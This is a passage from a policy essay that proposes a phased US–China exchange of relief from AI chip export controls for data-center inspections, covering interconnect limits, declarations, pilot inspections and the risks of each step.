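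Waiting therefore makes sense only if research on inspection advances faster than Chinese chipmaking. Scher and Thiergart think that most verification methods need years of development, but they consider one fairly simple method promising. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could wire chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Customers would still get their answers, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. At the speed assumed earlier, one group would take about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code, which is one of the things the company most wants to protect.

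Belfield describes another method that would reveal very little. An auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy, but not what it is computing.

A growing American lead would let Washington offer China relief from a smaller share of the controls, but it would also leave slightly less room for agreement, because both sides would value each chip more. If Chinese memory makers kept failing and the value of the controls rose by a third, China would accept monitoring in return for relief from half of them, and the United States would lift up to 56 percent.

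Delay also makes cheating harder to detect. If China's chips became so dispersed that the chance of the agreement working fell from 80 to 60 percent, the United States would lift no more than half of the controls, which is less than China needs today. Better training methods would also make detection harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that they cut the computing needed to reach a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 758 H200s today would take about 28 in three years, and inspectors would have to search for much smaller clusters.

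Some controls could make inspection easier. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls can concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree to monitoring. That is a reason to keep restricting sales to countries outside an agreement, even while relaxing the controls on China.

### A phased exchange

An exchange could start with steps that involve no chips, so that each side learns about the other before giving up anything it cannot get back. The batch sizes and other terms below are invented.

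1. **Declarations.** On the same day, each government lists its advanced chips and its large data centers. They exchange national totals, but seal the individual entries by handing over only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code computed from its contents. When a government later reveals an entry, the other can check that it matches the code and that nobody has altered it. China risks drawing attention to smuggled chips, so it would need a promise that Washington will not use the list for export penalties. American companies risk revealing how much computing power they have. If one side leaves out a site, the other might not discover it for years. If it did, it could stop the exchange before it had sold a chip or admitted an inspector.
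2. **A pilot inspection.** Each side opens one commercial data center of about 10,000 chips. Inspectors count the chips, install cameras to show that none leave, and test the limits on connections. China risks showing foreigners how it runs a large cluster. It could reduce that risk by choosing a site full of lawfully bought H20s, which would reveal neither smuggling nor the performance of Huawei's chips. The United States risks espionage by Chinese inspectors, so it would choose a site without government customers. If inspectors caught either side using dummy servers or moving chips, the exchange would end before any sales.
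3. **Limited sales to monitored sites.** Washington licenses 5,000 H200s for the inspected Chinese site, and doubles the next batch each time inspectors account for all the earlier chips. The United States risks losing the chips it has delivered. China risks coming to depend on a supply that Washington can stop. If China expels the inspectors, it keeps the chips but gets no more. If Washington stops deliveries without cause, China can close the site.
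4. **Wider relief.** Both sides reveal their remaining entries, open all their large data centers, and allow some visits to undeclared buildings. Washington lifts most of the limits on chip sales but keeps those on chipmaking machines. The United States now risks much of its lead, and China risks showing a rival nearly all its computing. If inspectors find a secret cluster, sales stop at once and the controls return under terms agreed in advance. China would still have the chips, and the United States would still know where its data centers are.

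Even the first step would require preparation. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department, but The Straits Times reports that Washington has no equivalent office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the two countries lack the "bureaucratic scaffolding" to develop and carry out agreements on AI.

Beijing might not want the H200s in the third step. It might prefer a promise of no new controls while inspections continued, which Washington could withdraw if China cheated. After the November rule, Beijing would find the promise more believable if Congress wrote it into law.

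China can punish broken promises in a way Iran could not. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension was due to expire in late November. Beijing could tie those exports to chip deliveries, so that stopping one would stop the other. It could also keep its most sensitive sites sealed until Congress approved the relief.

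Each side has a reason to comply as long as it expects to gain more from the remaining steps than from cheating now. That incentive is weakest at the end, when neither side has anything left to deliver. Washington could keep the exchange from ending by always holding back the newest generation of chips, and China could respond by granting inspectors access for only one year at a time.

### Chips cannot be recalled

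The obvious objection to the third and fourth steps is that Washington cannot recall chips once they are sold. Cameras at a monitored site would show trucks taking the chips away but would not stop them.

Selling the chips in small batches limits the damage. After five batches, China would have received 155,000 H200s, less than 3 percent of the roughly 6 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk's estimates imply it already has. If China's total doubled every year, their share would fall to well under 1 percent after two years. Washington could also start by renting out computing power instead of selling chips.

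These replies do not fully answer the objection. By the earlier arithmetic, 155,000 H200s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days, so a government planning one forbidden training run would not care what the chips were worth in two years. It would matter more that China could attempt the same run with chips it already has, which the United States cannot recall.

Scher and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own draft. As long as AI chips exist, a country that broke the agreement might build a dangerous system before others could stop it. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues reject this option because it would also end safe uses of AI, and they trust strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement. Enforcement is harder to rely on when the cheater has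 nuclear weapons. The objection is therefore weak against releasing the first batches of chips but serious against wider relief, which should wait until inspectors have shown they can catch a forbidden run early.

### Signals for moving

Washington could decide in advance which developments would make it move to the next step.

Chinese production is the easiest indicator to track. If the usable share of CXMT's advanced memory rose from a fifth to half, or if Huawei made many more chips in 2027 than Epoch AI expects, relief from export controls would be losing value and Washington should offer it sooner. If Huawei's output fell after its foreign memory ran out, Washington could spend longer testing inspection methods.

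A verification method should pass a test against people who are trying to defeat it. Engineers from both countries could hide training runs among ordinary work at a shared site while inspectors tried to find them. If inspectors caught five hidden runs out of five, we could be 95 percent confident that they catch more than half, which was roughly enough for a deal in the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model. They would need to catch 29 out of 29 to show with the same confidence that they catch more than 90 percent. Limited chip sales might begin after the easier test, and wider relief from export controls after the harder one.

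A serious AI incident could make racing more dangerous for both governments and each more willing to accept inspection. The Hugging Face attack helped put AI on the agenda in September but led to no inspections. Once the planned channel for reporting incidents is operating, the first serious incident will show whether Beijing uses it. Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to respond until the top leadership has decided what to say. If Beijing took days to answer, a monitoring agreement would need rules for what inspectors could do in the meantime.

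Washington would learn more about what it can trade from a Chinese request for relief than it does from China's protests. In 2026 Beijing did not publicly name a concession it would make to have the controls lifted. If Beijing asked for a specific chip, for advanced memory, or for a halt to new restrictions, Washington could reply by naming the site it wants to inspect first.
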